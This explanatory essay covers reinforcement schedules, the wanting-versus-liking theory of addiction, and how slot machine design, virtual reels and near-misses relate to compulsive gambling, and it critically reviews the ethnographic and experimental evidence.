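# Intermittent rewards and compulsive use in gambling machines and apps

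## Reward schedules, and the difference between wanting and liking

Intermittent reinforcement means rewarding an action only some of the time. Psychologists have studied it in laboratory animals since the 1930s. Slot machines pay out this way. Most spins lose, some win, and the player cannot predict which. Betting apps, video games that sell randomised items and social media feeds deliver rewards in a similarly irregular way.

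Some heavy users of these products say that they do not enjoy them, or wish they used them less, but keep using them. One interpretation is that anyone who pays for another spin must want it, and that the complaint is just talk. Another is that the complaint may express the person's reflective preference, meaning what he or she endorses on consideration, and that something in the product keeps the behaviour going. Research on animal learning bears on this question because it shows how the pattern of rewards affects persistence, as does neuroscience research on whether wanting a reward is the same as enjoying it.

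### Ratio schedules

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which responses earn a reward. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) catalogues the basic types, drawing on some 70,000 hours of recorded behaviour, most of it hungry pigeons pecking a key for grain. A fixed-ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses, such as every 100 pecks. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of responses needed for each reward varies unpredictably around a fixed average. A random-ratio schedule is a variable-ratio schedule in which every response has the same independent chance of reward, as on a slot machine.

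The variable ratio used in the laboratory is easily confused with the random ratio used in casinos. For one schedule, Ferster and Skinner scrambled a list of 19 numbers from 1 to 720, averaging about 360, so a pigeon never had to peck more than 720 times for food. On a random ratio with the same average, about one in seven runs without food would be longer than 720 pecks, and there is no upper limit. Haw (2022) argues that the two schedules differ in how many early wins and unrewarded trials they produce, and that this matters for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. That belief would be correct for the pigeon, because after 690 unrewarded pecks food had to arrive within the next 30, but it is false for a slot machine player, whose chance of winning on the next spin is the same after 690 losses as after none.

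Variable-ratio schedules tend to produce fast responding. One possible reason is that a bird on any ratio schedule eats more often when it pecks faster, and more frequent food might itself raise the pecking rate. Ferster and Skinner tested this by linking two boxes. One bird worked on a variable ratio, and each time it earned food, the next peck by a second bird in another room also produced food. The two birds ate equally often, but only the first bird's food depended on how many times it pecked. By the fourth session, the first bird was pecking 2 to 3 times a second and the second bird slightly less than once. The result was weaker in another pair, whose variable-ratio bird stopped working during a required run of 1,980 pecks. After retraining and eight more sessions, its overall rate was still about the same as its partner's.

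Unpredictability also made a difference when the average number of pecks per reward stayed the same. Ferster and Skinner moved birds from a variable ratio of 360 to a fixed ratio of 360. One bird began to pause after each reward, and it pecked only 250 times in the last 70 minutes of its third session. When the experimenters restored the variable ratio, the longer pauses went away. The usual explanation is that a bird on a fixed ratio is furthest from its next reward just after receiving one, whereas on a variable ratio any peck might produce food. But pecking on the variable ratio was not always steady. One bird sustained about 7 pecks a second in one session and stopped for more than an hour in the next.

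In "The Experimental Analysis of Behavior," a 1957 article in *American Scientist*, Skinner himself called the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" and wrote that a slight net reward keeps the pathological gambler very active (*Cumulative Record*, Chapter 10, quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022). He went further in *Science and Human Behavior*, calling the long-term net gain or loss "almost irrelevant" to the schedule's effectiveness (Chapter 6, excerpted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016).

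That last claim goes beyond the pigeon data. A pigeon that earns nothing has spent only effort, while a gambler also loses money. Very low returns did matter to the birds. Ferster and Skinner had to raise the average ratio gradually, and they report that a bird stops altogether if the average goes beyond a certain value. Skinner also observed, in Chapter 4 of *About Behaviorism* (another of the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts), that variable-ratio rewards sustain prospectors, inventors, scientists and artists, whose persistence people usually attribute to dedication. If he is right, the problem with slot machines cannot be the variable-ratio schedule alone.

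### Why intermittent reward slows extinction

Extinction is the decline of a response once rewards stop. It takes longer in animals that were rewarded for only some of their responses than in animals that were rewarded for every one. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, reports that it occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

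Arithmetic explains a good part of the effect. Suppose a machine pays on 1 spin in 10, at random. The chance of losing 20 spins in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so in 600 spins about seven of the roughly 60 wins are followed by at least 20 straight losses. Such a run is therefore weak evidence that the rewards have stopped. A player who initially saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone had switched the prizes off should, after 20 straight losses, still put the chance below 1%. The probability that a working machine loses every spin in a run falls below 5% only when the run reaches 29 spins, or 299 if the machine pays on 1 spin in 100. On a fixed ratio of 10, where every tenth response is rewarded, the first unrewarded tenth response shows that something has changed.

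*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives the general form of this explanation, that partial reward makes extinction harder to distinguish from training. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a related proposal, that persistence depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive rather than how many responses the animal has made. Two of Ferster and Skinner's records allow a rough estimate of the number of missed rewards. After training on an average ratio of 110 pecks per reward, a bird kept pecking at close to its usual rate for about 3,000 pecks without food. After training on an average of 173, the figure was about 5,000. Dividing by the ratios gives about 27 and 29 missed rewards. Two records are far too few to establish anything, but they show how thousands of responses can correspond to a modest number of missed rewards.

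Theories differ on what the animal learns. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises two of the classic ones. In frustration theory, the animal learns to keep responding while it anticipates disappointment. In sequential theory, it learns that a run of failures tends to end in a reward. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* instead treats extinction as the animal detecting a change in the rate of reward. It points out that the standard learning models, in which each missing reward slightly lowers an expectation, have never explained the experimental results on extinction and recovery from it.

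Partial reward produces more persistence than continuous reward, but it is less safe to rank the partial schedules against each other, as textbooks often do. Simply Psychology's *Schedules of Reinforcement*, for example, ranks the variable ratio as the most resistant to extinction of the four basic schedules and says that this helps to explain the pull of gambling. Ferster and Skinner's own records fit that ranking badly. They describe "fairly rapid extinction" after variable ratios, with most of the pecks coming early and the rate then falling sharply to zero. After a variable-interval schedule, which rewards the first response after an unpredictable length of time, one record contains 18,000 pecks at a continuously falling rate. The birds' histories and the sizes of the schedules differed, so these records do not settle the order either.

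Experimenters commonly measure compulsion by persistence in extinction, meaning how long a subject keeps responding after rewards stop. This measure needs care, because a sensible player would also take longer to give up on a machine that had always paid rarely. A long run of losses on such a machine is weaker evidence that it has stopped paying. The test also differs from a casino, where a working slot machine keeps paying and the gambler's difficulty is that it pays back less than it takes.

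### Wanting and liking

Research on reward schedules describes what people and animals do, but leaves open whether they enjoy it. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued since 1993 that the brain handles wanting a reward and liking it separately. They review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Liking is the pleasure felt when the reward arrives. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of the cues that announce it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean it in this technical sense, because it need not be a conscious desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts it with ordinary wanting, which has a goal that the person could state. "Wanting" in the technical sense depends more on cues and makes them conspicuous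 and attractive.

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by measuring rats' immediate facial reactions to tastes. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. If dopamine produced pleasure, drugs that block it should have weakened rats' reactions to sugar, but they did not. Even rats with 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions destroyed showed normal "liking" reactions when an experimenter ran a sweet solution into their mouths, though they never voluntarily ate or drank and pursued no other reward.

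Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food and eat more of it without increasing their positive facial reactions. In a later experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas, a region that can recruit the same motivational circuits, whenever the animals encountered a rod that gave them a mild shock. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two touches. The stimulated rats kept returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation did not make the shock pleasant.

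Evidence from people is similar. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced volunteers' wanting for rewards, including drugs, but not their liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave normal pleasure ratings to milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. When doctors treat such patients with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In another study, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. They said that both were worthless and insisted they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

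Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction adds that repeated drug use can sensitise this system in vulnerable people, so that wanting grows while liking stays level or falls. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which wanting rose among those who developed alcohol use disorder, while liking remained high and stable. Applied to gambling, this would mean that compulsion can grow even while play remains pleasurable. They built the theory for drugs and only more recently extended it to behavioural addictions. Their evidence for the extension is brain-imaging studies in which gambling cues set off unusually strong responses in compulsive gamblers, and animal work suggesting that uncertainty about a reward can make its cues more attractive. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* applies the distinction to play, linking wanting to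 the anticipation of a result and liking to the result itself.

The main dispute is whether a rat's face shows pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats whose forebrains have been surgically disconnected, and infants born without most of the forebrain, make the same faces at sweet tastes. A sceptic can conclude that the face is a brainstem reflex that occurs whether or not the animal feels anything. Berridge and Robinson call it an objective affective reaction, or implicit "liking", and so do not claim that it proves conscious enjoyment. They also have evidence against a fixed reflex, because their dopamine-depleted rats learned to gape at a once-liked sweet taste after taste-aversion training, and a drug that makes food more palatable by another chemical route increased the rats' positive reactions. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum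 roles in eating and hunger* argues that measuring pleasure by how much an animal eats or licks also measures wanting, because the animal has to approach the food.

Rolls makes a different objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He holds that a single specification of a goal, whether genetic or learned, produces both the work to obtain the reward and the emotion on receiving it, which is an efficient arrangement for evolution, and he calls the dissociation between wanting and liking "apparent". His argument gives a good reason to expect the two to go together in ordinary life, but it is less clear that it rules out their separation under drugs, brain damage or an artificial environment. The animal experiments establish that pursuit can separate from the measured reaction to a taste, while the evidence that it can separate from felt pleasure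 comes mainly from the human studies. Showing that this happens in a particular game or app would require evidence about that product.

### The cost of play

What persistence costs a gambler is easier to calculate. The house edge is the average share of each stake that the operator keeps, and the remainder is the return to player. The expected cost of an hour's play is then:

cost per hour = stake per spin × spins per hour × house edge

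A player who bets 1 dollar a spin at 600 spins an hour, or one every six seconds, stakes 600 dollars an hour. If the machine has a 10% edge, the player loses 60 dollars an hour on average. Most of the 600 dollars is winnings being bet again, so the player can start with much less, and a 10% edge can use up far more than 10% of the money they brought. Doubling the speed of play doubles the hourly cost, even if the odds and the stake per spin stay the same.

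Players can't easily see the average while they play. If the machine that pays on 1 spin in 10 pays 9 dollars for every win, it has the same 10% edge. The player collects 60 wins in an average hour. Roughly one hour in five ends with the player ahead, so whole sessions, like single spins, reward the player intermittently.

Anyone judging a gambling machine or app can ask three questions about each feature. Do people behave differently with the feature than otherwise similar people do without it? Do they report enjoying the product more or less, both at the time and on reflection? Did anyone intend the effect, or did a designer or an automated system keep the feature only because it raised revenue or use?

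## Video gambling machines in Las Vegas

Until the mid-1980s, table games such as blackjack and craps dominated American casinos, and slot machines stood in hallways or near the lifts, usually without seats. By the late 1990s the machines brought in twice as much money as all the table games combined. Las Vegas residents could also play them in supermarkets, drugstores and petrol stations. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the cultural anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described her study of the machines' players and designers. Several gamblers told her they were not playing to win, and one said it was not about enjoyment either.

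Schüll made several long visits to Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, one of which lasted eighteen months, from 1998 to 2000. She first studied casino architecture and management, then the residents who gambled, and then decided that she could not understand the gamblers without understanding the machines. To study the machines, she read years of manufacturers' trade magazines, went to industry conferences and interviewed executives, game developers and marketers. She met most of the gamblers through Gamblers Anonymous, a self-help group, and at a clinic for problem gamblers where she interned. Most of them called themselves addicts or problem gamblers. White women between thirty and fifty were the largest group, partly because she regularly attended women-only meetings.

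Interviews like these can reveal motives that a researcher would not have thought to ask about, and record what designers say they are trying to do, but they cannot show how common a motive is. At Gamblers Anonymous, Schüll was unlikely to meet people who were happy with their gambling. Because the gamblers she interviewed had all chosen to play, she also could not separate the effect of the machines from whatever had attracted them in the first place.

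On one day in 2002 she interviewed a young waitress who lived in a trailer park and played nickel machines, and an older businessman from a gated community who played dollar machines. She found their descriptions of playing almost interchangeable, and she attributes this to the machines they had in common. That may be right, but many of the gamblers she interviewed came from support groups and therapy, where people hear each other's stories and may pick up the same vocabulary.

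Schüll's quotations also need some care. In a 2005 article, a gambler called Diane says that she resents anyone breaking her trance and wants to hang a do-not-disturb sign on her back. In a later article drawn from the book, Schüll attributes the remark about the trance to a man called Randall and the one about the sign to a woman called Sharon. Ethnographers routinely change names to protect people, but here one speaker has become two. The named gamblers are better read as illustrations of what she heard than as separate witnesses.

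### The machine zone

Mollie took hotel reservations at the MGM Grand and played video poker, in which the machine deals five cards and the player decides which to keep and which to replace. Her weekend sessions grew into two-day binges that used up whole paychecks, and she cashed in her life insurance to pay for more. She told Schüll that winning had excited her at first, but that later she put any winnings straight back into the machine because she wanted "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters." She said her gambling was about being trapped, not about money or enjoyment.

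Gamblers use "the zone" to mean a state of absorption in which they lose track of time, their surroundings and the value of money. Sharon, a gambler who had trained as a doctor and dealt cards for a living, said that playing the machines was hardly gambling. She knew that each hand would win or lose and that she could then play another, which made the machine one of the few things in her life she felt certain about. *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's essay on Schüll's book, retells how one of Sharon's binges ended. After four days at a casino trying to lose all her money, she came home to sleep, found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those too. Gambling researchers call this "playing to extinction," where extinction means that the player's money runs out rather than that the rewards stop.

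Some of these players could find a win a nuisance. Schüll reports that Sharon preferred to gamble a jackpot away rather than collect it, because collecting meant waiting for the machine to pay out or for an attendant to come. Patsy, a welfare officer, was annoyed for the same reason when she hit a royal flush, the best hand in poker. Julie, a psychology student, said she kept the same pace on a day of moderate wins and losses, but a big win could keep her out of the zone.

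Payouts still mattered to these players. Julie also said that she played for credit so that she could sit there longer, and Lola, a buffet waitress, grew tense when she was down to twenty credits. A small win rewarded them with more play. A jackpot should have been more rewarding still, since it paid for hours of play, but it irritated them. This suggests that they cared more about not being interrupted in the moment than about how long they could play in total.

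The gamblers also described the zone as pleasant in some ways. Patsy said the machines were "like heaven" because she did not have to talk to them. Lola, who had four children and served customers all day, compared playing to a vacation from people. Robert Hunter, a psychologist who treated gamblers in Las Vegas, told Schüll that his patients talked about numbness or escape rather than excitement. Escape can be very welcome to someone with a lot to escape from, which complicates the claim that compulsive players get nothing they like from the machine.

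### How designers made play continuous

The industry calls the time a player stays at a machine "time on device." Designers wanted players to stay longer and make more bets per minute. *Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005) quotes the industry analyst Leslie Cummings, who wrote in 1997 that technology should make players "more productive," meaning that they should bet faster, for longer or with more money at risk.

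Cummings estimated that a player pulling a lever gets through about five games a minute, or 300 an hour, and that replacing the lever with a button can double this to 600. According to Schüll, experienced players reach 900 hands an hour. At a dollar a game and a 10% house edge, going from 300 games an hour to 900 raises the average loss from $30 an hour to $90.

Coins also slowed players down. A trade magazine complained in 1985 that people lost time feeding in five or six nickels and sometimes dropped them, which cost the casino money. Credits removed this delay. Winnings appear on a meter, and the player can bet them immediately instead of stopping with money in hand. Bill acceptors let players load a large bill at once. Schüll argues that credits also disguise the value of the cash. Julie similarly told her that a twenty-dollar bill stopped being a twenty-dollar bill once it was in the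 machine.

Video screens allowed even faster games, and some of the pressure for speed came from players. The manufacturer Silicon Gaming made a video poker machine on which animated hands dealt the cards. Experienced players found it too slow, so the company programmed the game to match each player's speed, and for the fastest players the cards simply appeared. Some still complained, and the company sped it up again. In *Addiction by Design*, Schüll says a complete game on modern machines takes three to four seconds.

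To keep people in their seats, one firm designed chairs without the hard edges that cut off circulation in the legs. Another slanted its screens at 38 degrees and put the controls within easy reach, so that players would not slouch and get tired. Players could order a drink or call a mechanic from the machine, and some machines had built-in televisions.

For a player with a fixed amount of money, time on device largely determines how much of it the casino gets. Someone who brings 50 dollars to a dollar machine with a 10% house edge loses about 10 dollars on average by leaving after 100 games, but all 50 by staying until the money is gone. A casino consultant quoted in The Chronicle of Higher Education wanted to "keep you there as long as humanly possible" because that is what makes people lose.

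With frequent small payouts, a player can count on a long session. In the earlier example, one machine pays 9 dollars on 1 spin in 10 and another pays 90 dollars on 1 spin in 100. Both have the same edge, and a player who starts with 50 dollars and bets a dollar a spin until it is gone gets 500 spins on average from either. But on the second machine, about 60% of players lose all 50 dollars without a single win, which takes five minutes at 600 spins an hour. On the first, only about 1 player in 200 does. Schüll (2013) reports that designers had spent the previous decade making games of the first type, which the trade calls "dribble-feed," usually by letting players bet on many lines at once.

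Designers and managers talked openly about these aims, so there is little doubt that they meant to prolong play. One designer told Schüll that the company's best customers were not interested in entertainment and wanted to be "totally absorbed." It is less clear that anyone meant to cause addiction. Connie Jones, the director of responsible gambling at the manufacturer International Gaming Technology, said that its designers did not think about addiction and were trying to beat their competitors. Schüll regards this as part of the problem, since a designer who looks only at revenue has no reason to notice whether it comes from contented or desperate customers.

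The trade sources are good evidence of what manufacturers and casino consultants were trying to do. They are less reliable on how much a button or a chair changed the way people played, because these companies and consultants were selling machines or advice.

### Player, machine or both

The American Gaming Association, the casino industry's lobby group, answered its critics in a 2010 paper, "Demystifying Slot Machines," which said the problem lies "within the individuals" and not in the products they abuse. In support, the industry points out that most customers come to no harm. *Addiction by Design* gives the usual estimates that 1 to 2% of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any given time and another 3 to 4% have less severe problems. The association has also argued that problem gambling has hardly become more common since 1976. If so, that would weaken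 the case against the machines, because they spread widely over the same period and more exposure should have produced more cases.

Critics reply that the general population is the wrong group to count, since many people in it never gamble. Some estimates put the share of regular gamblers with problems at 20%. Even then, four in five do not have a diagnosable problem, so the industry is right that a machine alone is not enough to produce one. But the machine can still contribute, just as alcohol contributes to alcoholism even though most drinkers do not become alcoholics. Harm also extends to players without a diagnosable problem. Schüll cites a 2011 Canadian report according to which most regular players sometimes overspend or lose track of time or money.

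Robert Breen, a psychiatrist at Brown University, found that regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. This was true even of people who had gambled regularly in other ways without trouble, which makes it harder to argue that they would have developed a problem with any form of gambling. But the finding is about how quickly addiction develops, so it cannot show what share of players become addicted.

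By 2000, more than 90% of the patients at Hunter's clinic were there because of video gambling. This doesn't by itself show that machines are more dangerous than other forms of gambling, because most Las Vegas residents had come to prefer them. In 1984, 30% of residents named machines as their preferred form of gambling, and ten years later 78% did. With that many machine players in the city, most patients would be machine players even if cards were just as dangerous. The clinic's figure is still higher than the residents', as critics of the machines would expect, but the two figures are six years apart and measure different things.

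Schüll attributes the addiction to the interaction between player and machine. She draws on the addiction researcher Howard Shaffer, who argues that the potential for addiction arises when repeated contact with something reliably changes how a person feels. Some people are more susceptible than others, and some objects produce the change faster or more dependably. In Schüll's view, the gambler and the designer are not equally responsible, because the gambler is trying to manage his or her own feelings while the designer is trying to influence other people's behaviour.

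Attributing the harm to an interaction between player and machine is more plausible than blaming either alone, but it leaves open whether the machine accounts for most of the harm or very little of it. Knowing how much harm would remain if the same people played a slower machine, or one that paid out differently, would help in deciding what to change, but fieldwork can't determine that.

### Dark flow

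Psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Ontario have tried to measure the zone with questionnaires. They call it "dark flow." The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used "flow" to mean complete absorption in an activity, which is usually considered good. The Waterloo group added "dark" because people absorbed in a slot machine can spend more money and time than they meant to.

For *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2017), Dixon, Stange and colleagues recruited 153 people in a casino lobby in Brantford, Ontario, and analysed the results of 136. All played slot machines at least monthly, and none was in treatment for problem gambling. The researchers sought people at every level of gambling severity, and 39 of the 136 scored as problem gamblers on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard screen. Each person played 250 spins on each of two simulated games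 in a real slot machine cabinet. In one game they bet 20 cents on a single line, and in the other a cent on each of 20 lines, which produced smaller but more frequent payouts. Both games returned 92.4% of the money staked.

After each game, the players rated how absorbed they had been ("I forgot everything around me") and how good they had felt ("I enjoyed it"). People with more severe gambling problems reported more absorption. On the 20-line game the correlation was .57, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Absorption also correlated with symptoms of depression, at .51. But the severity of gambling problems had almost no relation to how good players felt, with correlations of .09 on the 20-line game and zero on the other.

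Two later studies from the same group found weaker relations. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine Play* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021) reports both a 2019 replication and a new experiment with 110 players in Brantford.

| Study | Players | Absorption and problem gambling | Absorption and depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2017 | 136 | .57 | .51 |
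| Replication, 2019 | 129 | .25 | .46 |
| Kruger and colleagues, 2021 | 110 | .20 | −.02 |

The 2021 study found no link between absorption and depression. Kruger and colleagues suspect their method was responsible, because they interrupted the players every 50 spins to ask what they were thinking about, which probably broke their absorption. The sample was also different. Only 13 of the 110 players scored as problem gamblers, and about three quarters had depression scores in the normal range, which leaves less variation and makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, problem gambling and depression were correlated at .41 in this sample, so there was some variation. Two studies support the idea that depressed players become especially absorbed, and one counts against it.

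In the 2021 study, players who were more absorbed in the multiline game also reported feeling better while playing it, with a correlation of .62. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the zone is joyless for everyone who enters it. However, it does not show that depressed players enjoyed themselves, because people with more symptoms of depression reported, if anything, slightly less good feeling than others.

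Dixon and colleagues think that some depressed players gamble because becoming absorbed in the game stops them brooding, and that this relief encourages them to play again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. In a 2021 result that fits this explanation well, three quarters of the players preferred the multiline game to the single-line game but did not report more good feeling while playing it. Players who started with the multiline game did report less bad feeling than those who started with the single-line game. Some of the statements used to measure bad feeling were about being bored or thinking of other things, so the difference may partly reflect boredom.

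Relief should count as liking if the player feels it as pleasant. Someone whose worries lift for an hour has received something good, even without a thrill. Numbness is harder to classify, because a player who feels nothing may be better off than before without experiencing the improvement as pleasure. Gamblers have described both relief, as in Patsy's "heaven", and numbness, as Hunter's patients did.

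This also helps reconcile the questionnaires with Mollie's account. The Brantford players answered within minutes of finishing, and they risked none of their own money, since the researchers supplied the credits and paid everyone the same amount. Mollie was looking back on years of play that had consumed her paychecks. A person can find an hour at the machine soothing and later wish they had never started. It is still uncertain whether depressed players get relief, because neither Brantford study recorded how people felt just before they played.

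## Near-misses on slot machines

A near-miss on a slot machine is a losing outcome that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon when three cherries would have paid. Near-misses are useful in sport because a basketball player whose shot hits the rim can adjust the next one, but a slot machine's next spin has the same chance of winning after a near-miss as after any other loss. Manufacturers have built machines that show near-misses more often than ordinary reels would, and many researchers believe these outcomes keep people playing. The evidence that near-misses affect players' feelings is much stronger than the evidence that they change players' behavior.

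### How a machine produces extra near-misses

On a modern machine, a computer picks the result and the reels only display it. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes a random number generator that runs continuously through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly 1,000 a second. When the player bets, the machine takes the current value and looks up the matching reel positions.

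The stops on a slot machine's visible reel do not have to be equally likely. The software can hold a longer "virtual reel" for each visible one, and several virtual stops can lead to the same visible stop. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 studies in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* and reported that near-misses often result from virtual reels, which make the positions next to high-paying symbols more likely to come up.

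Suppose a machine has three visible reels with 22 stops each, and each reel has one jackpot symbol with a blank on either side. The virtual reel has 64 stops. One puts the jackpot symbol on the payline, the line across the window where the symbols have to match. Six put the blank above the jackpot symbol on the payline, and six put the blank below it there. The other 19 visible stops share the remaining 51 virtual stops.

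| Outcome | All 22 visible stops equally likely | With the virtual reel |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the payline, on a given reel | 1 in 22 | 1 in 64 |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below the payline, on a given reel | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 5 |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below the payline, on at least one reel | 25% of spins | 46% of spins |
| Jackpot symbol on the payline on all three reels | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |

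A player who judged the odds from the visible reels would overestimate the chance of the jackpot by a factor of about 25. The jackpot symbol would appear beside the payline on nearly half of all spins.

A manufacturer can also give the jackpot symbol more virtual stops on some reels than on others. If the symbol has four stops on each of the first two reels and one on the third, the jackpot comes up once in 16,384 spins. The odds are the same with two stops on each of the first two reels and four on the third. But the first arrangement shows two jackpot symbols followed by a miss about once in 260 spins, compared with about once in 1,092 for the second.

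Virtual reels also allow the longer odds that a machine with a very large prize needs. Three reels of 22 stops have only 10,648 combinations, so without weighting, the odds of the jackpot could be no longer than 1 in 10,648. The need for longer odds explains why a manufacturer would give blanks more virtual stops than the jackpot symbol, but not why the extra stops would go to the two blanks beside that symbol, since adding them to any other blanks would lengthen the odds just as much.

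In the late 1980s, Nevada's gaming regulators ruled against a more direct method of producing near-misses. Machines made by Universal, a Japanese company, first determined at random whether the player had won. If the player had lost, a second program chose a losing combination to display, favouring those that looked like near-jackpots. The regulators held that the displayed combination had to be random, and Universal had to change its machines. Virtual reels stayed legal because the machine picks a stop for each reel at random and shows that stop. A player could not tell which method had produced a near-miss. According to Barton and colleagues, Queensland, in Australia, took a broader approach and banned the intentional design of near-misses.

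### Skinner's hypothesis and the early experiments

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner wrote that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to play the machine, and that this reinforcement "costs the owner of the device nothing." He relied on conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself. Cherries accompany payouts, so two cherries might have some of the effect of a payout.

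Pisklak and colleagues think the theory behind this is out of date. Later research showed that a signal becomes rewarding when it predicts a reward, not merely when it accompanies one. A completed near-miss predicts nothing about the next spin. A cherry on the first reel does raise the odds of winning that spin, but they doubt that such a brief improvement could keep anyone gambling.

Their review covers the main attempts to test whether near-misses prolong play. In 1967, Strickland and Grote had rural high-school students play 100 trials on a slot machine. For some students, winning symbols appeared more often on the reels that stopped first, which produced more near-misses. Significantly more of these students chose to keep playing afterwards, but the students who continued played about the same number of trials in both groups. Reid tried to replicate the result in 1986, once with cards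 and once with simulated slot machines. The slot machine version showed the same pattern, but neither replication reached statistical significance.

In the most frequently cited experiment (Kassinove and Schare, 2001), participants played 50 trials for money on a simulated four-reel machine, with near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. The experimenters then removed both wins and near-misses and let participants play for as long as they liked.

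| Near-misses during the first 50 trials | Mean further plays | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.88 | 8.06 |
| 30% | 10.26 | 11.47 |
| 45% | 6.66 | 8.22 |

Kassinove and Schare proposed that near-misses were too rare at 15% for players to associate them with winning, and so common at 45% that the association wore off. Researchers still cite 30% as the rate that best sustains play. For example, King-Parker and Sharman (2026) use it as a benchmark for roulette in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*.

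Pisklak and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the result. First, the standard deviations are larger than the means, which suggests that most people stopped quickly and a few played on for a long time. If the number of plays in the 30% group had followed a bell curve, nearly a fifth of the group would have made fewer than zero plays. A few persistent players can raise the average in such data, and the statistical test Kassinove and Schare used was poorly suited to data of this kind. Second, nobody saw a near-miss while persistence was being measured, so the supposed reinforcer was absent when it should have been having its effect. The effect was also small. The largest gap between groups is about four plays, or less than half a minute at 600 spins an hour.

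In a study by Côté and colleagues (2003), participants played 48 trials for money on a three-reel video machine, with 9 wins and 12 near-misses. The wins then stopped for everyone, but only one of two groups continued to see near-misses. That group played significantly longer than the other.

The experimenters had placed a near-miss directly before every win, so a near-miss in the first phase meant a 75% chance of winning on the next trial, while any other outcome meant no chance. Players who noticed this had a good reason to continue after a near-miss, which players of a real slot machine would not have. The groups also differed in how easily they could tell that something had changed. One lost only its wins, but the other lost two kinds of outcome at once and may have realised sooner that the machine had stopped paying.

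Ghezzi and colleagues (2006) tried to replicate the results of Strickland and Grote and of Kassinove and Schare by having people play a simulated machine for points. The rate of near-misses affected persistence in only one of three experiments, where the most effective rate was 66%. MacLin and colleagues (2007) let recreational slot players choose among machines with 15%, 30% and 45% near-misses. After the wins stopped, people persisted longest at 45%, though the differences were not significant. If near-misses do prolong play, the results of these experiments differ on how frequent they need to be.

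### Null results in pigeons and people

In Pisklak and colleagues' own experiments, hungry pigeons pecked a white circle to light up three more circles from left to right. Three red circles brought food. In a near-miss the first two were red, and in a "far miss" the last two were. Both had two red circles, but only the near-miss looked like a win until the last circle lit up. Each kind of outcome came up 20% of the time.

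After fifteen 90-minute sessions on this schedule, the experimenters withdrew the food and replaced the wins with extra near-misses or extra far misses. Each bird went through both conditions, with retraining in between. Eight birds averaged 613 pecks with near-misses and 784 with far misses. In a second version, in which losing positions lit up blue instead of staying dark, eight birds averaged 678 pecks with near-misses and 573 with far misses. The two differences were in opposite directions, and neither was significant.

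The human version used 296 psychology students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five. This returned 160% of the money staked, far more than any casino does. Even so, 118 students cashed out before finishing the first 300 plays. For the other 178, near-misses or far misses then replaced the wins, and the researchers found no significant difference in how long they continued. By their calculation, the data were about 2.4 times as likely if near-misses had no effect as if they had one. This is weak evidence for no effect, and the researchers could easily have missed a small effect because they had chosen the sample size to detect a medium one.

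A third experiment affects how much can be concluded from any of these tests. Eight more pigeons saw a circle of one colour that always came before food and a circle of another colour that never did. They pecked almost exclusively at the first circle, although pecking it had no effect, so they had almost certainly learned that it signalled food. But when the food stopped, they persisted no longer if that circle appeared on 80% of trials than if it appeared on 20%.

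Pisklak and colleagues conclude that persistence after rewards stop is an unreliable test for conditioned reinforcement. This weakens the studies by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues, which used the same kind of test, as well as Pisklak and colleagues' own null results. Even a signal that always preceded food made no difference to persistence, so a near-miss could hardly be expected to, even if it might affect play on a machine that was still paying out.

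King-Parker and Sharman report another objection, that the experiments left out visual features of real machines such as spinning reels. Pisklak and colleagues deliberately used plain shapes, reasoning that a real near-miss effect should not depend on decoration. Their circles still lit up one after another, so the tasks kept at least some of the suspense of reels stopping in turn.

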